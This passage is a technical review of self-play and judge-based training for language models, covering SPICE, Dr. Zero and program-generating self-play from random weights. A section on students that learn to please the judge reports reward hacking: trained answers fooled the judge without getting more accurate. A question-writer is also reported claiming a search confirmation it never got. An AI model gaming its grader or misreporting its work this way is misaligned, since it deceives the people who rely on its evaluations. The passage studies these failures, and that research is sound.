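Averaged over the two columns, the version with a frozen judge gained 7.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the full system. Training the judge mattered more as the run went on. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off while the full system kept improving through the tenth round. With a smaller judge of three billion parameters, training the judge added 1.7 points to the average instead of 3.1.

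### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

J-Zero has no outside check on whether its judge is improving. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests its judge against a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system, from the University of Cambridge and partners including Nvidia, improves agents by rewriting the code and instructions around a language model without changing the model's weights. It then keeps the versions that score well. The name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

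The system divides its search into periods. Within each period, one frozen judge grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces new candidate judges and tests them on examples with known answers. Judges of scientific papers are tested on papers that people accepted or rejected, and judges of proofs are tested on Olympiad solutions that people graded. At the end of the period, the best candidate replaces the old judge if it does better on these examples.

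The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its results. A judge that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. This makes it harder for a judge to win through a few lucky results.

When a new judge takes over, the software erases every score that depended on the old one. Without this step, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Because erasing scores means grading old work again, the system replaces judges less and less often. If each judge is replaced after twice as many evaluations as the last, the total regrading is at most twice the evaluation budget.

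In a blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues ask who evaluates the evaluator. They write that a judge trained on human examples "just moves the problem one level higher", because the agents eventually outgrow it too. They let the judge change but test every replacement partly on the human examples. They concede that this ties the judge to what those examples can measure, and hope to add other objectives so the examples serve only as a guardrail.

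The results were best for writing papers. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the system's papers, compared with 21.8% from a version with a fixed judge and a similar search budget. Excluding one reviewer that the system itself had evolved, the averages are 42.0% and 25.7%. The reviewers also disagreed, with one accepting 2% of the system's papers and another 81%, so the higher average doesn't show that the papers were good science.

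In proof writing, the best agent scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. That lead disappears without the system's own grader, and the hand-designed system still earned full marks more often. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the work as preliminary and says longer runs are needed to see how far it can go.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

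In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model does the work, judges it and decides how to organise it. The system, MASS, has no professor, since GPT-5.5 wrote its 12 research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

For each task, the model writes a plan that divides the work among several copies of itself. The copies carry out the plan, the judge compares the result with the best so far, and the model revises the plan using the judge's comments. Once the model has a good plan, the system runs that plan 18 times, the judge ranks the results in a tournament, and the model trains on the records of the best 15. Lee and colleagues remove the plan from the main instructions before training, so that the model learns to organise the work without it.

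After two cycles, Qwen3.6-27B scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as before on four sets of research tasks. This ratio rises when the work improves or the output gets shorter. On MLR-Bench, the raw score rose from 1.58 to 2.40, but on DSBench it rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so nearly all the gain there came from shorter output. On Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work outside the four sets, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2.

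The judge improved without any training in judging. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. Lee and colleagues found that the model's ability to improve its plans was the main limit on speed, since using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than using it for both judging and planning. Comparing two finished projects, with code and results to inspect, may be easier than judging an essay. But the judge could agree with the other models and still be wrong, because the models can share a bias.

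### Judges that prefer their own style

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

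*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) makes a similar distinction by using judges from other model families to decide when a model's preference for its own work is justified.

The bias remained with or without a list of marking criteria, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families.

If a judge adds the same bonus to every answer to a request, the bonus has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the average score for each request. A judge's bias towards its own writing style matters when some answers resemble that style more than others, because training then pushes the student towards it.

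Iacob and colleagues tried a stronger remedy. The reviewer that evolved with a fixed judging test accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer, they collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI and human papers, but it agreed with only 80% of the human decisions, fewer than the lenient reviewer had. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI and human papers are equally good, and the new reward penalised reviewers for accepting the collected AI papers regardless of their quality.

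### Judges that reward length and polish

Judges can give high marks to long, confident answers that aren't right. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some judges gave high scores to long medical answers even when the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions. Models can also grade their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

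J-Zero's training reduced its judge's preference for polished answers. On pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the run. When the better answer was also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. These pairs came from a separate test, so the judge had not simply learned to recognise its training examples.

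### Students that learn to please the judge

A judge's fixed bias becomes more serious when a student trains on its judgments. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured against an answer key the model never saw, stayed at about 20%.

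The new wrong answers contained arithmetic errors and did not rely on tricks of length or format. They were neatly presented and shorter on average. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

Zhou made the student answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. This matters because the judge can be fooled only on wrong answers, so if the student's accuracy is a, the acceptance rate can exceed it by at most 1 − a. When the model was allowed to reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was only about nine points. The risk of the judge being fooled is therefore greatest on hard problems, which are the kind a professor tries to write.

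Using other judges didn't solve the problem, as the table shows.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the student's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average after training was 65%. Training the student against this panel from the start didn't help either. The judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so requiring them all to agree removes fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

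When the judge was told to solve the problem itself while looking at the student's answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the student's and accept only an exact match. With this second method as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout self-play.

This remedy loses the main advantage of using a judge, because the judge now has to solve the problem itself, not just recognise a solution. If the student finds a correct answer that the judge can't find, the judge will reject it. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so it cannot be used to mark an essay or a research plan.

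## SPICE and Dr. Zero: problems drawn from documents and search

A professor can also take its answers from a document that the student can't see, even when the professor couldn't have answered the questions from memory. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that trains one model as both professor and student this way.

### A question about a hidden passage

SPICE draws its passages from 20,000 documents, half mathematical web pages and half general ones. The professor (the Challenger in the paper) reads a passage and writes a question with its answer. The question is either multiple choice with four options or requires a short answer, such as a number or a formula. The student (the Reasoner) receives only the question and attempts it eight times. The software compares each attempt with the professor's answer.

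If the student's pass rate is p, the professor's reward for a question in the right format is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

This equals 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.82 when a quarter or three quarters do, and 0.04 when all or none do. The professor loses 0.1 for a badly formatted question.

Liu and colleagues show two questions that the professor wrote from the same passage about the solar system. After 50 training steps, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. After 480 steps, it described an alien moon as wide as ours, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The moon and the star look equally large, so their widths divided by their distances must be equal:

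3,475 / 374,000 = 1,391,000 / d.

This gives a distance d of about 149.7 million km. The closest option was 149.6 million km, the passage's figure for the distance from Earth to the Sun. An early version of the student guessed that the star was a thousand times farther away than the moon and chose the wrong option. A later version set up the ratio and chose correctly, although a student could also have done so by recognising Earth's distance from the Sun.

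### What the difference in knowledge adds

When a model writes questions from memory and then answers them, the professor has no information that the student lacks. A passage hidden from the student gives the professor new topics. The choice of documents also affects what the student learns, as the results for Qwen3-4B-Base show.

| Documents | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
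| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General pages only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical pages only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The passage also supplies an answer that doesn't depend on a vote among the student's attempts. If the professor had found the counting problem from the start of this report in a textbook, it could have copied the correct answer, 400, and the software would have marked the student's most common answer, 466, as wrong.

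This answer is only partly independent, because the same model reads the passage and writes the answer key. SPICE's software checks the format of a question but not whether the passage supports the answer. For the eclipse question, the professor also had to get the geometry right.

### The same loop without documents

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training with documents raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 35.8% to 43.9%. The same loop without documents reached 40.7%, so the documents added 3.2 of the 8.1 points gained.

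In the paper's main results, SPICE scores 44.9% and R-Zero, which uses no documents, scores 39.5%. In the same results, SPICE's score for OctoThinker-8B is identical to that of the best competing system on seven of the eleven tests. This is unlikely to happen by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Tests by other groups are therefore useful. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both SPICE and R-Zero in *WIST*. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) ran SPICE in *DARC*, and Wei and colleagues compared those scores with their own run of R-Zero when they tested DiagEvo. The table shows how many points higher SPICE scored than R-Zero. The last column covers nine of the eleven tests.

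| Starting model | SPICE paper | WIST paper | DARC and DiagEvo papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

SPICE was ahead in every comparison, but usually by less than its developers reported, and only very slightly on Qwen3-8B-Base. Li and colleagues gave SPICE only mathematical documents, which may have lowered its scores. DiagEvo also improves on R-Zero, but without documents. It uses an outside model to diagnose the student's mistakes, and it reached 57.4% on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 53.9% for SPICE.

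Training the professor still helped when documents were available. Liu and colleagues gave the same documents to a fixed professor with 32 billion parameters, eight times as many as its student. That student reached 43.0%, compared with 44.9% for the small model trained as both professor and student.

WIST replaces the fixed collection with the open web. It takes the name of a subject, divides it into smaller topics, searches for pages on each, and returns more often to topics where the student succeeds on only some attempts. With medicine as the subject, it raised Qwen3-8B-Base's medical score by 14.8 points.

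### Dr. Zero and chains of searches

SPICE's student has to answer from memory or by reasoning. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) instead gives both the professor (the proposer) and the student (the solver) a search engine for English Wikipedia. The student can find the same pages as the professor but isn't told which ones the professor used or in what order.

The professor receives a document and a number of hops, which are the items in a chain of facts. It picks a person, event or detail from the document as the first hop, searches for a related fact to use as the next, and repeats this until the chain has the required number of hops. It then writes a question that mentions only the first hop and whose answer is the last. One question in the paper is where Octavie Coudreau's husband was born. The student has to find that her husband was Henri Coudreau, then that he was born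 in Sonnac. This chain has three hops and takes two searches. For every ten questions, the professor writes four with one hop, three with two, two with three and one with four.

The student attempts each question five times. If k attempts match the professor's answer, the professor earns

(5 − k) / 4,

or 0 if k is 0 or 5. One success therefore earns 1 and four earn 0.25. This is Absolute Zero's reward, 1 − p, multiplied by 1.25. The professor can earn up to 0.5 more for using the search tool correctly and keeping to the required format.

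A reward that peaked at a pass rate of about one half scored slightly worse after one round, 29.5% instead of 30.4%. Liu and colleagues report the opposite for SPICE, which scored 44.9% with a reward that peaks at one half and 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward. However, all eleven test scores behind the 40.7% match those the paper lists for the complete Absolute Zero system, so that figure may not come from a test of the reward alone.

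### Comparing questions with the same number of hops

Searching makes every attempt slow. To train the professor with GRPO, Yue and colleagues would need 20 runs per document, four for the professor to write questions and 16 for the student to attempt each question four times. Their own method, hop-grouped relative policy optimization (HRPO), needs six, one to write a question and five to attempt it.

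Because each document yields only one question, HRPO compares that question with the questions in the batch that have the same number of hops. Suppose a four-hop question gets a reward of 0.5, while four-hop questions average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its advantage is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 = +1. If one-hop questions average 0.6 with the same standard deviation, a one-hop question with a reward of 0.5 has an advantage of −0.5. Yue and colleagues found that using a single average for all questions often made training fail.

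HRPO reduced the compute needed to train the professor from GRPO's 85 GPU-hours per round to 33, and the student's final average was slightly higher (32.6% against 32.0%). GRPO still did better on three of the four tests that require several searches.

### Results against human-written questions

The main comparison is with Search-R1, which trains a model to use the same search engine on human-written questions and answers. The table gives averages over three tests of single facts and four tests that require combining several facts. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

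| Student | Training | Single facts | Several facts | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | R-Zero with search added | 42.4% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| | Dr. Zero | 46.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| | Search-R1 | 40.8% | 26.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dr. Zero | 47.7% | 29.3% | 37.2% |
| | Search-R1 | 46.9% | 32.1% | 38.4% |

Dr. Zero performed nearly as well overall as training on human questions. It did better on questions about single facts and worse on questions that combined facts, even though its professor's main task was to write multi-step questions. It still scored well above R-Zero, whose professor wrote single-step questions 96% of the time.

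Most of the progress came early. The smaller student scored 30.4% after one round, 31.9% after two and 32.6% after three. The larger student's score fell from 37.2% to 36.0% in the third round, and the table shows its second-round score.

When Yue and colleagues removed the starting document but kept the search engine, the smaller student's score after one round fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. The professor could still look up facts, but it had to choose its own topics. The drop is some of the best evidence that documents help by making questions more varied.

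### Questions the pages don't support

Dr. Zero's professor can still write a bad question when it has access to the right pages. From a document about welding, it asked which formula uses the carbon equivalent to determine whether a spot weld will fail, and gave the answer as "The carbon equivalent formula". In another case, it looked for a footballer who had played for Melbourne in both the 1988 and 2000 Grand Finals. Its search results didn't name one, so it chose Robert Harvey from memory and then wrote that a further search had confirmed him. Harvey played for a different club, St Kilda.

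The professor earns no difficulty reward if none of the student's attempts match its answer, but the student starts as a copy of the same model and may make the same wrong guess.

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, added a direct check that each question can be answered. Their professor starts from a known answer, taken from public training sets, and searches for clues that lead to it. Before a question goes into training, the student has to answer it using the pages the professor found. The check is essential because this professor earns 1 − p even when p is 0, so an impossible question would otherwise earn the full reward.

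A question can pass this check and still be faulty. For example, a professor that has read five biographies can ask who was born earliest. The student can answer with those five pages in front of it, but not by searching, because the question doesn't specify which five people it means. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed unrelated pages into the check to make such questions more likely to fail. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

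| Version | Single facts | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the professor's pages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated pages added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated pages added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training gained almost nothing.

DARC uses a judge to reject questions unrelated to the document. A copy of the student then reads the document and answers each remaining question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label for the student, which can't see the document. This vote should be more reliable than R-Zero's because the copy has the relevant text, but if it misreads a sentence the same way every time, the pseudo-label will still be wrong.

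Multi-step questions can also be easier than they look. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchMaster*, found that a professor could browse several pages and still write a question that one of them answers. A pass rate doesn't reveal this, since a student can fail half the time on a simple lookup. SearchMaster therefore looks at the successful attempt with the fewest distinct searches, h, and pays the professor

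0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1).

If successful attempts took three, seven and twelve searches, h is 3 and the reward is 0.44. The system also discards questions that a frozen copy of the original model can answer without searching. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's score across six search tests from 38.2% to 51.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 51.3% to 62.5%.

Another approach is to record the links between documents before the professor starts. *SPARK* (2026) turns scientific papers into a graph of connected facts, and the professor writes its questions from that graph. The graph worked better than plain text, and its advantage grew with the number of hops.

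### How little human data makes a difference

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small number of human-written questions and answers, rather than documents, to R-Zero's loop. Its system, R-Few, uses either 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 examples in WebInstruct, a collection drawn from the web.

The professor's prompt for each question contains zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The student trains on human questions as well as the professor's, provided its pass rate on them is between 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives averages over nine tests and includes General-Reasoner, which trained on the full collection.

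| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With about 2,300 human examples, R-Few scored 1.7 points higher than R-Zero for the smaller model and 1.4 points higher for the larger. With about 11,600 examples, or 5% of the full collection, the larger model slightly outperformed the one trained on the full collection, but the smaller model remained 3.6 points behind. The paper doesn't compare R-Few with a student trained only on the same human examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better professor questions and how much from the human questions themselves.

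The examples kept the professor's questions from drifting. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions became much longer and so contained more distinct word pairs. In R-Few, variety and length both stayed stable.

### What documents can't correct

In R-Zero, the student's answers help determine the next answer key, so errors it learns can carry over into the key and grow. Taking answers from documents prevents this because the text doesn't change with the student, but any errors in the text remain. For example, a page from before 2006 may list nine planets in the solar system. If the student answers eight half the time and nine the other half, SPICE gives the professor the full reward and trains the student towards nine. Checking the answer against the page wouldn't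 catch the error, because the page gives the same number.

Drawing a question from a document also doesn't guarantee that it has only one answer. SPICE instructs the professor to look for other interpretations, but a model that missed an ambiguity when it wrote the question may well miss it again. Some worthwhile questions have no single answer in any document. In *SCOPE* (2026), a professor that had read about the sinking of the cargo ship El Faro first asked for the name of the hurricane and the number of crew lost. Two rounds later, it asked whether the sinking was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure. The later question demands more of the student, but no sentence in the text gives an answer to grade against.

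Web pages may also contain the questions that researchers later use to test the student, which would make the training look more effective than it is. WIST blocks certain web addresses to reduce this risk.

All these systems depend on human writing. They can add to the supply of human-made problems by turning one page into many exercises or connecting two pages that nobody had connected before. But they don't extend human knowledge, because the answers are either already written down or follow from the writing by steps the professor can already take. For example, a professor that read Tycho Brahe's journal could ask where Mars was on a particular night and take the answer from the page, but it could not set Kepler's laws as the answer unless it had already worked them out.

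## Self-play from random weights, with no human text

Minimo, which learned from a few axioms, is the only language model covered in detail so far that began without human text. In September 2026, Levine and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Stanford went further by removing the subject matter as well. Their professor and student, which the paper calls the generator and learner, are two small networks that start from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did. The professor writes short computer programs, a simulated machine runs them, and the student learns to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, the unit in which computers store text, pictures and sound.

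A student with random weights would fail every mathematics problem and learn nothing, like Karpathy's agent that pressed keys at random. Predicting bytes avoids this because the student assigns a probability to every possible next byte, so even a slightly better guess lowers its error. The correct answer is the next byte the program prints, so the machine running it can check the student's prediction, as the Python interpreter checks answers in Absolute Zero.

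### A machine that can run any program

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and tape. Levine and colleagues used one with eight instructions, based on the minimal programming language Brainfuck. The instructions move left or right along the tape, add or subtract 1, begin or end a loop, print a byte, and read a random byte. The researchers also added ten shortcuts for common combinations, such as setting a cell of the tape to zero.

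One program that appeared during training is

```
+[.++]
```

Every cell on the tape starts at 0, and the first `+` raises the current cell to 1. The brackets repeat the code between them until the cell holds 0. On each pass, the full stop prints the cell and `++` adds 2, so the program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. After 255 the cell wraps round to 1, so it never reaches 0 and the program keeps printing until it hits the length limit.

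Every string of these instructions runs, whereas a random string of characters is almost never a working Python program. The machine ignores unmatched brackets, treats the tape as a circle and stops any program that takes too long. So even an untrained professor can produce training data from the first round.

### A reward that excludes noise

Levine and colleagues first considered rewarding the professor for sequences that the student found hard to predict. But a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by printing random bytes, from which the student learns nothing. Rewarding medium difficulty would not solve this, because a program that alternates a fixed byte with a random one stays half predictable however long the student trains, as with the randomly failing test that could score well under the pass-rate reward in Self-play SWE-RL.

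Their reward instead depends on whether a sequence would continue what the student has recently been learning. For each of the student's weights, let g be the gradient of its error on the new sequence, as in *CompassPlay*, and let d be the weight's value halfway through the run so far minus its value now. In round 1,000, for example, the comparison is with round 500. Let P be the step size that the training software currently uses for that weight. The professor's reward is

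|Σ P g d|,

where the sum runs over all the weights. Leaving aside P and the absolute value, the sum is roughly how much the student's error on this sequence would rise if its weights went back to where they were at the halfway point. It is large when recent training has helped with this kind of sequence and there is still more to learn.

In this example, the student has only two weights, P is 1 for both, and d is (3, 1). The table shows the reward for three programs, using invented gradients. Error is in bits per byte, where 0 is perfect prediction and 8 is the error from giving all 256 byte values equal probability.

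| Program | Output | Student's error | Gradient g | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+[.]` | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| `+[.++]` | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 2 | (0.4, 0.1) | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 |
| `+[>,.<]` | random bytes | 8 | (0.3, −0.9) | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The constant sequence has a gradient of zero because the student has already mastered it. The random sequence has the largest gradient, because any run of random bytes contains accidental repeats that the student could memorise. But those repeats differ from one sequence to the next, so their effects on the weights tend to cancel out over many rounds, while the effects of a pattern shared by many sequences add up. In a network with a million or more weights, a gradient unrelated to the accumulated change will give a sum close to zero.

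In each round, the professor writes new programs, and the software adds old ones and slightly altered versions of programs that earned rewards. The student trains on the outputs of all these programs. The professor trains on the rewards with a rule similar to GRPO, plus a penalty if its choice of instructions strays too far from random.

### Solomonoff induction

The idea of learning from arbitrary programs comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict what follows 1, 3, 5, 7, the method uses every program whose output starts with those four numbers, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program that keeps adding 2 predicts 9. Another could print the same four numbers and then 200, but it needs extra instructions, so it counts for less. With enough data, the method predicts almost as well as someone who knows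 which computable process produced the data.

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) approximated it by training networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, so that the networks learn common patterns in advance. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, explains why random programs are useful by comparing a monkey at a typewriter with one at a computer. The first would have to type every letter of Shakespeare correctly, while the second would only have to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which is shorter. Random programs therefore print structured sequences far more often than random typing does.

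Bloem generated the data with random neural networks instead of programs, and found that students trained on it predicted real text and code better than chance and improved with size. Levine and colleagues added a professor that searches for useful programs. This loses some of the theory's guarantee, because the student now learns from programs the professor selects rather than from Solomonoff's weighting of programs.

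### Predicting text, pictures, sound and DNA

Levine and colleagues trained students on up to 34 billion bytes of program output. The largest students had 24.4 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the seven-billion-parameter models in the Absolute Zero experiments. They were then tested on web text, code, formal proofs, small photographs, recorded speech, classical melodies and human DNA, all converted to bytes and none of it used in training. But each prediction could draw on up to about 4,000 preceding bytes, so a student that had never trained on English could still use the common letters and recurring groups of letters in a passage to predict what came next.

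As computing power increased, the error on each kind of data fell along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A / C^b,

where C is the compute, E is a floor that the error approaches, and b sets how quickly it does so. For web text, b was 0.123, which means that ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Published exponents for models trained directly on text are 0.048 to 0.099. For code and formal proofs, self-play had smaller exponents than direct training, and for images and sound they were similar or larger. These exponents compare only how quickly the error approaches the floor. A self-play student's floor can be much higher.

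The next table shows errors for one-million-parameter students, averaging the predictions of several training runs. The lower rows change the professor's reward.

| Source of the programs | Web text | C code | DNA | Melodies | Speech | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs, no professor | 7.75 | 7.92 | 3.02 | 7.09 | 3.93 | 7.83 |
| Self-play | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.29 | 2.20 | 2.27 | 5.96 |
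| No absolute value in the reward | 5.06 | 4.10 | 2.45 | 2.21 | 2.45 | 6.14 |
| Rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 2.50 | 3.26 | 2.91 | 7.14 |
| Compared with the previous round only | 6.39 | 4.95 | 3.22 | 3.35 | 3.39 | 7.22 |
| Paid for the actual drop in error | 7.40 | 6.37 | 3.57 | 4.14 | 3.67 | 7.59 |

Self-play did far better than random programs, but some drops below 8 require little learning. The DNA data uses only eight of the 256 byte values, so a student that learns only which eight and guesses evenly among them scores 3. The student scored about 3 after training on random programs and 2.29 after self-play.

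The most revealing change is shuffling, which gives each program another program's reward so that the professor cannot learn which programs are useful. Students still kept between 61% and 83% of the improvement over random programs, except on photographs, where they kept 37%. Some of the benefit must therefore come from other parts of the system. One possible source is the store of programs to alter, which keeps examples of every length and loop depth and so favours more complex programs than chance would supply. As in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, varied problems seem to account for much of the gain, more than the professor's reward does.

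Rewarding the actual drop in error on a sequence after one update worked much worse, even though it seems like a more direct measure of learning. Some runs with this reward failed outright, as did some that looked back only one round, and these failures make both averages look worse.

Random programs may also be a weak baseline for judging self-play. In Bloem's tests, random neural networks produced better training data than random programs, at least for predicting Wikipedia. Levine and colleagues did compare self-play with a stronger alternative, random grammars, which are sets of rules that build sequences by nesting phrases inside each other. The grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, which have that kind of structure, and worse results on images, music and speech.

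### Number sequences and learning from examples

The researchers searched the professor's programs for five kinds of number sequence and estimated how long random sampling would take to find each one. All the sequences wrap round at 256.

| Sequence | Example output | First seen in self-play | Expected with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | round 0 | round 105 |
| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | round 256 | after round 53,000 |
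| Fibonacci | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | round 512 | after round 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | round 512 | after round 53,000 |
| Cubic | 0, 254, 236, 74 | round 512 | after round 53,000 |

The arithmetic sequence isn't evidence about the professor's training, because it appeared in round 0, before the professor had been trained. The other four are better evidence, since none of them appeared among 164 million random programs. The experiments don't establish that these sequences caused the student's improvement on text or images, and Levine and colleagues suggest removing them from the training data to find out.

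A separate test supports the claim that the professor improved. The researchers saved versions of the professor at different stages, used them to write fixed collections of programs, and trained new students on each collection. Students had lower errors on text, sound and images when their collection included programs from later versions. Those collections also scored higher on epiplexity, a measure from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) of how much non-random structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

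The student also learned to work out a task from examples without further training. For instance, given 3, 5, 8, then 10, 7, 17, then 20, 4, it must infer that the third number is the sum of the first two and answer 24. With few examples, it mostly repeated common bytes or copied earlier ones. After about four, it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight it also got the first four right. It reached nearly 100% on reversing a string, looking up a value in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack (a pile where the last item added is the first removed). Students trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars were strong only at looking up pairs.

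### Patterns without facts

The self-play student still predicts web text far worse than a model trained on real text. Its error of 5.34 bits per byte means that it typically gives the correct next byte a probability of about 1 in 40. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models on web text and reached between 0.98 and 0.87 bits per byte, a typical probability of slightly more than 1 in 2. The comparison is rough because those models had 179 to 561 million parameters and were tested on different web pages, but differences in size alone are unlikely to explain such a gap.

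Levine and colleagues explain it by separating two things that a model normally learns together, universal structure and contingent information. Universal structure means patterns that turn up in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and counting. Contingent information holds only for the particular world the data came from. A student could learn from programs that a name mentioned once in a passage is likely to occur again, but not that Paris is the capital of France, or even how to spell "capital", because nothing in the machine depends on either. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) likewise reports, from the university's announcement, that the method can't teach facts about the real world without exposure to it.

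The paper puts this into a formula for the error:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information the model has received, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. More self-play increases only D_u, so the third term never shrinks and the error levels off at a higher value than it would with real data.

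Because the exponents are similar, Levine and colleagues cautiously suggest that learning universal structure may also explain an important part of what ordinary models gain from more text. The formula is weak evidence for this because it yields the observed curve only if self-play produces useful structure at a steady power-law rate, and nobody has measured that rate separately.

Levine and colleagues also used some real data to choose settings such as the learning rate, picking those that gave the lowest error on samples of web text and DNA. The students never trained on these samples, but the results for text and DNA are slightly less independent than the rest.

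### Whether it speeds up training on real text

If self-play teaches general patterns, a student that has been through it should need less real data afterwards. Levine and colleagues trained their largest self-play student and an identical network with random weights on text, photographs and sound. The self-play student was ahead throughout on all three. It finished learning after 320 million bytes of sound instead of 496 million, and after 421 million bytes of photographs instead of 588 million. The difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end, so the main benefit was speed. The researchers left the computing power used for self-play out of the comparison, reasoning that one student can be the starting point for many later models.

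Bloem found something similar with random networks. After training on about 20 million artificial examples, a student reached roughly its final error on Wikipedia and on Linux code about a million examples sooner than a new network did.

Tests on larger models are less encouraging. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, warmed up models of 400 million to three billion parameters on grids whose cells change step by step, all following the same randomly generated rule. They reported that this improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made learning up to 1.6 times as fast. Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments and at first found a gain of 5.4%. But when they changed the scale of some of the model's random starting weights, the model without a warm-up improved by 9%, and the warm-up no longer gave an advantage.

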